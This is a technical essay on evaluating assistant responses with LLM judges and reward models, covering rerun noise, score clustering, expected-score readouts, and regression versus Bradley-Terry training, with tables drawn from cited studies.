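| Rerun noise | Score the same responses several times | Averaging several runs | Scoring each response once at temperature zero, which only hides the noise |

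At temperature zero, the judge outputs its most probable score, which hides the noise when 7 and 8 are almost equally probable. A trivial change in the prompt could then switch the score from one to the other, and the developer would have no warning.

### Ten scores for every response

Girrbach, Su and colleagues measured all three faults on the same data in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025). They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a training dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve open models scored each response on 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales, without seeing a reference answer or the other response. The judging prompt described every score and asked for written feedback before the number. Each model scored each response ten times at temperature 0.7.

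The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 and Selene-70B (a model trained for judging), gave a response its most frequent score in 70% to 80% of runs. Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B did so in 40% to 50%. These figures slightly overstate consistency because the most frequent score comes from the same ten runs. Ten scores drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 5 would match their own most frequent value 38% of the time.

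The scores also clustered near the top of the 1-to-10 scale. Preferred responses often averaged above 8, and rejected ones averaged only slightly less. Qwen2.5 and Selene gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. With gaps this small, a one-point change between reruns can easily reverse the ranking of a pair.

Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred response scored strictly higher and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between the two is the share of ties. The table gives the resulting percentages for four judges.

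| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tied | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Selene 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 6.2 |
| Selene 70B | 1 to 10 | 56.4 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 to 5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 to 10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
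| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

Doubling the number of points on the scale reduced ties for every judge, but not every judge broke them accurately. Llama 70B's tie rate fell by 15 percentage points, and about 11 of those points went to the preferred response. InternLM's fell by 35 percentage points, split almost exactly evenly between right and wrong choices, which is no better than chance.

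Two details limit these results. The preferences came from GPT-4, so a "wrong" verdict only means that the judge disagreed with GPT-4. The 10-point prompt printed in the appendix describes ten scores but includes two instructions to write an integer between 1 and 5. The averages above 8 show that the judges mostly followed the descriptions, but the contradiction may have added noise.

### Rerun noise in other tests

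In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score news summaries. They measured how well repeated scores of the same summary agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4's repeated scores had an alpha of 0.587, slightly lower than the 0.659 between different human annotators.

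Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open judges three times each with identical settings. On a yes-or-no question about whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Comparisons were no more consistent than ratings. When the judges chose the better of two MT-Bench conversations, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively, and Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the pairs.

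On 1-to-5 ratings of summaries, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy, but every judge had a low alpha for fluency. This may be partly because the fluency scores cluster on one value. If a judge gives 95% of summaries a 5, two unrelated runs would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives an alpha just below zero. A low alpha can therefore mean that the judge is erratic or that it gives almost everything the same score, and the share of scores that change between runs shows which is the case.

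Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested two remedies on the yes-or-no task. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and they conclude that removing the variation hurts performance. Those losses are no larger than the ordinary spread between single runs, so the evidence for harm is weak, though the evidence that voting helps is better.

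In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) drew five scores at temperature 1 from each of five small or inexpensive models. Averaging the five scores raised the correlation with GPT-4's scores by about 0.05 on average. The correlation rose in 19 of 20 combinations of model and criterion and was unchanged in the other. Mistral, the most consistent judge, gained least, as expected if averaging works by removing noise. The gains may not carry over fully to human ratings, since the comparison was with another language model's scores.

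### Why scores cluster

The simplest explanation for scores clustering near the top of the scale is that most of the responses are good. An assistant that handles easy prompts well should get mostly high scores, and a judge that spread them evenly from 1 to 10 would be wrong. But response quality can't explain why judges score the same responses differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for solutions to research-level maths problems over much of a 1-to-10 scale, while two Qwen3 models put most of theirs near 10.

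Scores also cluster away from the top of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports three judges that gave too few 0s and 5s on a clinical scale from 0 to 5, and too many 1s and 4s. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models placed 44% to 67% of political texts in the middle category, depending on the scale, but rated most texts low or high for sentiment. A general tendency to give high scores would not produce these patterns.

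Researchers have directly tested two causes of judges' preference for certain scores. The first is alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after alignment and found that the preference was weaker or absent before and stronger afterwards. Unaligned models were still usually worse judges, because they follow instructions less well and this outweighed the benefit of less biased scores.

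The other tested cause is a preference for particular numbers, regardless of the response being scored. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five open models to pick a random number from the scoring range. None of them gave every number the same probability, as a model with no preference would. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest number, for example, while Qwen and Mistral tended to favor 1. The preferences also changed when the range changed and when the prompt described a scoring task.

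They then lowered the probability of each judge's favorite numbers and raised that of the others. On average, this improved the rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain for sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation had been close to zero. Without Llama, the average rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

The correction barely helped when judges rated the helpfulness of responses, the task closest to grading an assistant. Four of the five judges gave most responses a 3 out of 4, although the most common human score was 4. These models had shown little preference for 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. A bias toward certain digits therefore causes clustering on some tasks, but it doesn't explain the cluster at 3 here.

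The choice of range also changes the scores a judge gives, as Kim and colleagues found. Other common explanations of clustering remain conjecture:

- **Habits in human rating data.** On a 1-to-100 scale, Stureborg and colleagues found peaks at round numbers such as 80 and 90, with 95 also very common, and almost no scores below 60. School marks look similar, and people also favor round numbers. The models may have learned both habits from human text, but Stureborg and colleagues leave this as an open question.
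- **No comparison answer.** Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses seem strong when a judge sees them alone. They didn't test this by adding a comparison answer and measuring the change in clustering. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a response with a lower score can still win a direct comparison, which shows that the two formats can disagree but not why scores cluster.
- **Vague criteria.** Lee and colleagues varied the definition of each criterion from none to a full paragraph. Longer definitions tended to make repeated scores more consistent, though the pattern was uneven. This bears on rerun noise, and they didn't measure clustering.

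A small example from law suggests that better instructions won't always be enough. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 Thai bar-exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5, on a scale that allowed half points. Another grader's scores for the same essays ranged from 4 to 10. Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses that engaged with the rubric, so the problem arose when it turned its judgment into a number.

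### Three ways to read a score

The most common readout is the most likely score, also called the mode, which a developer gets by running the judge at temperature zero. The second approach is to run the judge several times at a higher temperature and average the results. The third uses the probabilities directly:

expected score = the sum of k × p(k) / the sum of p(k), over every score k on the scale

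Here p(k) is the probability of the token for score k. Dividing by the total corrects for any probability on tokens other than scores. For the answer from the start of this section, the expected score is 8 × 0.55 + 7 × 0.45 = 7.55. A second answer with probability 0.55 on 8 and 0.45 on 9 has an expected score of 8 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.45 = 8.45.

| Readout | First answer (8 or 7) | Second answer (8 or 9) |
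|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 8 | 8 |
| One run at temperature 1 | 8 (55%) or 7 (45%) | 8 (55%) or 9 (45%) |
| Mean of ten runs | usually 7.4 to 7.7 | usually 8.3 to 8.6 |
| Expected score | 7.55 | 8.45 |

The two answers always tie when each is given its most likely score. When one score is sampled for each answer instead, the second answer wins about 70% of the time and ties the rest. The expected score distinguishes them in one call, without sampling.

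G-Eval, a 2023 method for evaluating generated text, popularized this readout, which weights each score by its probability. OpenAI didn't provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by sampling 20 scores at temperature 1. Many developers still have to estimate probabilities by sampling because their judge's provider returns only text.

The argument for the expected score depends on the measure of error. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) explains it through RAIL (regression-aware inference), which Lukasik and others proposed in 2024. Suppose the judge's probabilities are right, so that the first answer deserves an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 7 with probability 0.45. Reporting 8 gives the best chance of being exactly right, but its average squared error is 0.45 because it is one point too high 45% of the time. Reporting 7.55 is never exactly right, but its average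 squared error is about 0.25, the lowest any number can achieve. The expected score is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants small squared errors, and the most likely score for one who wants the correct category.

The probabilities may be wrong, however. When Chiang and colleagues computed expected scores from Mistral-7B's probabilities without extra training, the correlation with reference scores averaged only 0.25 across four datasets. The average rose to 0.62 after they trained the model with a squared-error loss, which the next section covers.

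Changing the readout can also change a decision. With a pass mark of 8, the first answer passes on its most likely score, fails on its expected score, and passes in 55% of single runs. A developer needs to check a pass mark chosen for one readout before using it with another.

### How many runs to average

The number of runs needed depends on whether the developer wants a precise score for each response or only for the assistant as a whole. In the example, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging n runs divides this by the square root of n, so ten runs leave a standard error of about 0.16.

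If two responses have expected scores that differ by 0.2, their averages would come out in the wrong order nearly 20% of the time with ten runs each, and about 2% of the time with 50. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* used 64 runs per solution, and its GPT-OSS judges ranked the solutions almost the same way under three different prompts, with correlations above 0.9. Averaging had removed most of the noise between runs, but the prompts still shifted the scores themselves.

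An assistant's average over many prompts needs far fewer repetitions. With 500 prompts and one run each, rerun noise adds an error of only about 0.02 to the mean. Extra judge calls are then more useful on new prompts, which also reduce the error from testing only a sample of the possible questions.

A developer should also collect one score per call. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four scores in one answer, its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human scores. The model predicts each later score from text that includes the earlier ones.

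### Mean against mode

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the expected score (the mean) with the most likely score (the mode). The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, and their task was to identify the response that people preferred in RewardBench and MT-Bench. A tie counted as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These cases combine four judges, three ways of asking, prompts with and without reasoning, and five sets of questions, so they are not independent experiments.

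The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

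Ties account for nearly all of the mean's advantage. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs. The mean was higher for the right response in 69% of those ties, whereas a tie counts as 50%. The expected gain is therefore 0.35 × 19, or about 6.7 percentage points, and the observed gain was 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 points, and the observed gain was 4.0.

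A finer scale was a poor substitute for taking the mean of the judge's score distribution. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, and Llama's fell only to 24%. The judges still mostly used a few of the numbers. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole number on the 99-point scale left only 3% of GPT-4o's pairs tied, because the mean also reflects the other scores to which the judge gave some probability.

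Stureborg and colleagues had found averaging less helpful. Taking the mean of ten GPT-4 runs raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.40 on a 1-to-5 scale, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.39 on a 1-to-10 scale. The comparison also changed the temperature, from 0 for the single run to 1 for the ten runs, and ten runs only estimate the expected score. Still, the result is a reason to test averaging on a ten-point scale before relying on it.

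### Reasoning before the score

Many prompts ask for an explanation before the number, which changes what the score probabilities represent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's score probabilities on the 9-point scale had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Once the judge has written that an answer "is accurate but omits fixed-rate loans", that text nearly determines the score. The probabilities at the score token therefore don't reflect the uncertainty about which explanation the judge would write.

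This narrowing makes the mean nearly the same as the mode, so the mean has less advantage over it. In 30 of the 40 cases where judges gave scores, the mean was more accurate without reasoning than with it. For GPT-4o the difference was small, and reasoning made the mode slightly more accurate.

Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and used a single explanation each time, so their results don't show that judges should avoid reasoning. When small models had to name the better of two responses without scoring them, reasoning usually helped, often by a wide margin. The experiment also predates most current judges, many of which reason at length by default.

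A developer who wants both the explanation and the judge's uncertainty can generate several explanations, each followed by a score, and average the scores. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but Stureborg and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, averaging ten scores at each temperature. They found that prompts with reasoning worked best at temperatures of about 0.5 or higher, where the explanations varied, but that a single score without reasoning at temperature zero did better and cost less.

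### What probabilities and activations recover

Girrbach and colleagues tested the expected score alongside two other readouts. The first was the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether a response was good. The second was the output of a probe, a small model (in the simplest case a weighted sum) that predicts whether a response is good from the judge's activations, the numbers the judge computes internally while processing text. They took these activations from the point where the judge is about to write its rating. They trained the probe either on the Tülu preferences or on data that treated strong models' responses as good and weak models' as bad.

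The table shows how often each readout agreed with the preferred response, averaged over ten datasets. The researchers broke ties between written scores at random.

| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
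| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For the top three judges, the expected score recovered 4 to 6 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from the prompt, because the judges wrote feedback before the written score but not before the expected score. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the readout matters more. Llama-3.1-8B's worst and best figures on RewardBench differ by 9.7 points. Removing the reasoning accounts for 2.6 of those points, and switching from the mode to the mean accounts for the other 7.1.

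The gains were larger for ranking many responses to one prompt. Twenty-two models answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini ranked the answers to each prompt. Using the expected score raised the rank correlation with that ranking from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4. Whole-number scores leave many ties to break among 22 responses because only a few of the scores are in regular use.

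Agreement with ratings from 1 to 5 hardly changed. The average correlation went from 0.63 to 0.64 for Selene, from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama, and stayed at 0.59 for Phi-4. The expected score helps separate close responses, but that doesn't show it measures the level of quality better. The probability of "yes" did worse on this test because it was usually close to 0 or 1.

The expected score failed for two judges, Prometheus and Qwen. Prometheus couldn't follow a prompt that asked for a bare number, but a probe on the same model reached 73%, so the model did contain the information. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities, but a simpler cause seems likely, which is how Qwen tokenizes numbers. Their scale ran from 0 to 10, and Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a 10 begins with the token "1". A formula that looks only at the next token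 would then count a 10 as a 1. This would explain why Qwen3 14B's expected scores had a negative correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking, −0.15, and why Llama and Phi-4, which have a single token for 10, were unaffected. Nobody has tested this explanation on their data, but a simple precaution is to use a scale with only single-digit scores, such as 1 to 9, or to check how the judge tokenizes 10.

### Fewer ties, same spacing

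The expected score can fall anywhere between whole numbers, so two responses tie only if their score probabilities average to exactly the same value. But not every difference is real. Expected scores of 7.56 and 7.55 put one response ahead, although the judge has barely distinguished them.

Taking the expected score doesn't remove clustering either. If a judge gives most responses a 7 or an 8, most expected scores will fall between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues say that stretching and shifting these values "effectively solves the calibration issues". Stretching the interval from 7 to 8 over the whole scale would spread the scores out, but it wouldn't add information about the responses or show where the pass mark should be.

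Like any average of scores, the expected score also treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. This assumption doesn't always affect which answer ranks higher. In the worked example, the second answer stochastically dominates the first, so no renumbering that keeps the scores in order can reverse their ranking. But the 0.9-point gap between them depends on how the scores are spaced.

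In other cases, the spacing between scores also affects which answer ranks higher. Suppose the judge is certain that answer C deserves an 8, but gives answer D a 0.55 probability of deserving a 7 and a 0.45 probability of deserving a 9. Averaging the scores as ordinary numbers puts C ahead, 8.0 to 7.9. But D should rank higher if the step from 8 to 9 represents more than 1.22 times as much quality as the step from 7 to 8. This is quite possible for the invented judge described earlier, whose bands widen towards the top. An expected score has decimals because the judge is uncertain, but calculating it still assumes that the whole numbers are equally spaced in quality.

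## Training a model to predict ratings by squared error

A judge that explains its score before giving it may write hundreds of tokens per response. A reward model uses about as much compute to score a response as it takes to generate one token, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A developer with millions of responses to score therefore often collects ratings for a small share of them and trains a reward model to predict the rest, usually by squared-error regression. The trained model estimates the average score that a response would get. The cut points behind the scores determine whether that average can be used in place of utility.

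### The mean as the best guess

Suppose four annotators give a response 2, 4, 4 and 5, and a model has to predict all four scores with one number, c. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (score − c)² = variance of the scores + (mean score − c)²

The choice of c affects only the second part, which is zero when c is the mean, 3.75. Minimizing the average absolute error instead would give the median, 4.

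A reward model is trained to minimize squared error across all responses at once. Most responses in a training set have only one score or a few, so the model has to pool scores from responses it represents similarly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its prediction approaches the conditional mean, which is the average score given the information the model can extract from the prompt and the response.

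The average that the model learns to predict depends on which ratings went into the labels. HelpSteer2 collected three to five ratings for each response and removed outliers before averaging the rest. If three annotators give a response 4 and two give it 1, the plain mean is 2.8, but the three most similar ratings average 4. A model trained on the 4 gets no information about the two annotators who thought the response was bad.

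### The mean score under the threshold model

In the threshold model, a score is 1 plus the number of cut points that the judge's impression exceeds. The chance that the impression u + e exceeds tₖ is 1 − F(tₖ − u). If the noise is symmetric, as logistic and normal noise are, this equals F(u − tₖ). Adding up these chances gives

mean score = 1 + the sum, over every cut point tₖ, of F(u − tₖ)

Every term rises with u, so the mean score rises too. If the cut points and the noise are the same for all responses, a perfect squared-error model ranks the responses by utility.

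The mean rises fastest where several cut points lie close together, and barely at all well above the last one.

Suppose a judge has logistic noise and cut points at −3, −2, −1 and 1, so the 4 band is twice as wide as the 2 or 3 band. For a response with a utility of 0, the chances of scoring at least 2, 3, 4 and 5 are F(3) = 0.95, F(2) = 0.88, F(1) = 0.73 and F(−1) = 0.27. These add up to 2.83, and adding the minimum score of 1 gives a mean score of 3.83.

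| Utility | Mean score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.83 | |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 4.85 | 0.19 |

The order is right, but the spacing is wrong because the first unit of utility adds two and a half times as many points as the third.

This matters when someone averages the predictions. Suppose half of one assistant's responses have a utility of 0 and half have a utility of 3, for a mean of 1.5, while every response from a second assistant has a utility of 1.1. The first assistant's mean score is 4.34 and the second's is 4.36, so the assistant with the lower mean utility scores higher. A better reward model wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would produce these mean scores.

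The preference for the steady assistant comes from where the judge happened to put its cut points, not from any value users may place on consistency. With cut points at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the erratic assistant would score 2.42, higher than the 2.33 for an assistant that always delivered 1.6.

A developer who knew the cut points, which the models in the next section estimate, could convert each predicted score back to a utility before averaging. But the conversion magnifies errors near the top of the scale. Between utilities of 2 and 3 in this example, an error of 0.1 points in the predicted score becomes an error of about half a unit of utility.

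### When the order fails too

The argument that regression preserves order depends on all ratings having the same cut points and noise level. Real datasets mix raters, tasks and styles of response. The table keeps the earlier judge for the travel post and changes one thing for each of the others.

| Response | Utility | Cut points | Noise | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel post | 1.0 | −3, −2, −1, 1 | Normal spread | 4.32 |
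| Legal answer | 1.5 | −2, −1, 0, 2 | Normal spread | 4.09 |
| Poem | 2.0 | −3, −2, −1, 1 | Twice the spread | 4.24 |

The response with the lowest utility now has the highest mean score. The legal answer has a lower mean because stricter raters judged it, and the poem has a lower mean because people disagree more about poems. Near the top of a scale, disagreement lowers the mean because scores have more room to fall than to rise. Near the bottom, it would raise the mean.

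A regression model reproduces these differences whenever it can identify the kind of response. For example, if it can identify legal advice, it learns to predict scores at the level that legal raters use. Assigning raters at random fixes the problem of severity, because every response then gets the same mix of strict and lenient raters, and the average of several rising curves is still a rising curve. Random assignment doesn't help with the poem, because its noise comes from the subject.

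The damage also depends on where the cut points vary. If they differ only between prompts, responses to the same prompt are still ranked correctly, which is enough for picking the best one. But that ranking can be wrong if raters are more lenient towards long or confident responses.

### Bradley-Terry training

Pairwise comparisons avoid the cut points altogether, because nobody has to translate an impression into a number. Lambert begins the textbook's chapter on reward models with this approach, which remains the standard one. The model gives the chosen response a reward r₁ and the rejected one a reward r₂, and the loss for the pair is

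loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic curve. If the chosen response is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and 73% prefer the first. The loss is then lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) = 0.73, which puts the first response ahead by 1.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so rewards of 0 and 1 fit as well as rewards of 50 and 51. Comparisons normally involve two responses to the same prompt, so the constant added to both rewards is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave the responses in one benchmark rewards between −33.5 and 2.7. Nobody can tell whether a reward of −4 is good without seeing the rewards of other responses to that prompt, so a developer can't set a pass mark for these rewards.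 A developer can set one for a regression model trained on the same project's ratings, because it mostly returns values between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful.

The size of the gaps is also less certain than the formula suggests. If every annotator prefers the first response, no finite gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Most preference datasets have one final label per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. The gaps then depend on how far the model generalizes from one pair to similar pairs with the opposite label, and on when the developer stops training.

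Some datasets record a degree of preference, and two variants of the loss use it. With m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", they are

margin loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r₁ − r₂)

The margin loss pushes the gap between the two responses' scores above m. The scaled loss counts a "much better" verdict as three "slightly better" ones. If two annotators call A slightly better and a third calls B much better, it counts two votes for A and three for B. Both losses treat ordered labels as quantities, which brings back the spacing problem that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

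### Regression against comparisons on the same responses

Comparing the two methods fairly requires high-quality ratings and high-quality comparisons of the same responses. Researchers at NVIDIA knew of no public dataset with both, so *HelpSteer2-Preference* adds comparisons to HelpSteer2. That dataset has roughly 10,000 prompts, each with two rated responses. Three to five annotators compared each pair, marking which response was better and choosing one of three degrees of preference. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

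The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better response.

| Training | From scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

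The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on a test of this size. The paper concludes that the type of label matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in it. It also finds that the two types of label complement each other, since the scaled loss improved a model already trained on the ratings.

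This evidence comes from one large model from 2024 on one dataset. RewardBench checks only which response in a pair gets the higher reward. Regression should do well at that, because it preserves order when the cut points and noise are stable. The benchmark doesn't measure whether either model gets the spacing between rewards right. Spacing usually matters in reinforcement learning, so a tie on RewardBench doesn't show that the two models are interchangeable for that use.

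*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used the same two datasets to train 40 smaller models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, and got a very different result. Regression beat the regular Bradley-Terry loss on 37 of them, and its average advantage over all 40 was 13 points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached 83.2% with regression and 68.7% with Bradley-Terry.

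They argue that regression depends less on the quality of the base model, and that the gap shrinks for stronger models and could disappear at 70 billion parameters. Their figures don't support this very well. The gap was 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B, the two strongest regression models, but 28 for Falcon3-10B, the largest model. Two of the three models that did better with Bradley-Terry were among the weakest in the study.

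A simpler explanation is that the Bradley-Terry models had much less training. They made one pass over 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. The regression models made two passes over roughly 20,000 responses, or about 600 updates, with five scores per response and a choice of higher learning rates. Ahrabian and colleagues report overfitting and instability in the Bradley-Terry runs. But 14 of the 40 Bradley-Terry models scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%, which seems at least as consistent with too little training. The regression models also got some help from comparisons, because the researchers chose the weights for combining the five predicted scores by testing them on preference pairs.

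Ties account for part of the difference in data. Annotators had to pick a winner, but their average verdict still rounded to zero for 22% of the pairs. The NVIDIA researchers dropped these pairs, and also dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed too widely. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no outcome for a tie, so a model trained with it gets no direct evidence that two responses are about equally good, whereas a regression model can learn this from two ratings of 3.

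Ratings lose information as well. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. That may be why combining the two kinds of label worked better than either alone.

I read the two studies together as weak evidence that regression works better on small budgets, and no evidence that either method is better in general. A fair test would give both methods the same responses and the same number of updates, and score them on the spacing of their predicted ratings as well as the order.

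### Ratings and comparisons that disagree

Converting ratings to comparisons, or the reverse, would be harmless if both measured the same utility. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison, using responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. GPT-3.5 rated responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of them, and human annotators did the same on a smaller set.

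| Result | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 42% | 41% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 49% | 45% |
| They give opposite winners | 9% | 14% |

Bansal and colleagues report this as disagreement on about 60% of pairs. Most of the disagreement involves ties, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed more than a third of the time, for both GPT-3.5 and people.

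In the paper, a fourth annotator who compared the same pairs as three others agreed with them 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on one side as half an agreement. By the same rule, the human ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time, so changing the format caused no more disagreement than changing the annotator. The two figures pool annotators slightly differently, but much of the headline 60% disagreement is probably ordinary noise on responses of similar quality.

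Some of it seems to come from the format. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the one with more information and called the other dull. Annotators who rated them separately penalized the more informative one for being dense and not following the instructions. Annotators are more likely to check a response against the request when they see it alone than when a second response draws their attention to the differences.

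Bansal and colleagues also trained two reward models, one on GPT-3.5's comparisons and one, by regression, on its ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. They used each model to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points over a random pick, and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When they rated responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model.

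The paper concludes that evaluation favors whichever format the training used, but the results clearly support only half of that. The comparison-trained model did better on one test. The second pair of results shows no clear difference, because a win rate on 553 instructions has a standard error of about two points.

However, each usable comparison cost about four times as much as a rating. The 24,600 ratings cost $150, and the 46,500 comparisons, each run in both orders to control for position effects, cost $600. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, which the training loss can't use.

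### When comparing beats scoring

Comparisons can be worth collecting even though anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that scores need not contain at least as much information as a comparison, because the two may have different kinds of noise.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in seven experiments with 100 crowdworkers each. Some workers gave numbers, such as a person's age or the relevance of an image to a search. Others saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors, treating a tie as half an error. For taglines and search results, which have no right answer, they counted disagreements between workers instead.

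| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
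| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People made fewer errors on every task when comparing, and they took less time. They evidently don't compare two cities by estimating both distances and subtracting. But the last two tasks, which are the closest to rating an assistant's response, have some of the smallest gaps. Some of the time saved may come from pairing the items, which leaves fewer answers to give.

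A comparison still carries less information than a good score, since it has only two outcomes. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how noisy scores must be before comparisons give better estimates. If n scores are spread evenly over d items and each score has noise of variance σ², the best achievable squared error per item is dσ²/n. The error for comparisons is also proportional to d/n, but with a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Comparisons thus give better estimates if their noise is low enough.

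The theorem doesn't establish how low. Its upper bound for comparisons is at least 400,000 times its lower bound. The gap grows when some items are much better than others, because when one item always wins a comparison, the results give little information about how much better it is.

When two responses are nearly equal in quality and the noise is normal, one comparison gives more information about their difference than two finely graded scores if its noise variance is below 64% of the scores' combined noise variance. A rater who compares by silently scoring both responses has 100% of that variance, so the developer would do better to ask for the scores. Comparisons are more informative when seeing the responses side by side removes enough noise, for example by cancelling a rater's mood or severity.

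This may not happen with language models. The judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier reran were no more consistent when comparing than when rating. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few comparisons and a few ratings on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each. Developers could do the same with judges, using pairs in which they have planted an error.

### Training judges on their expected score

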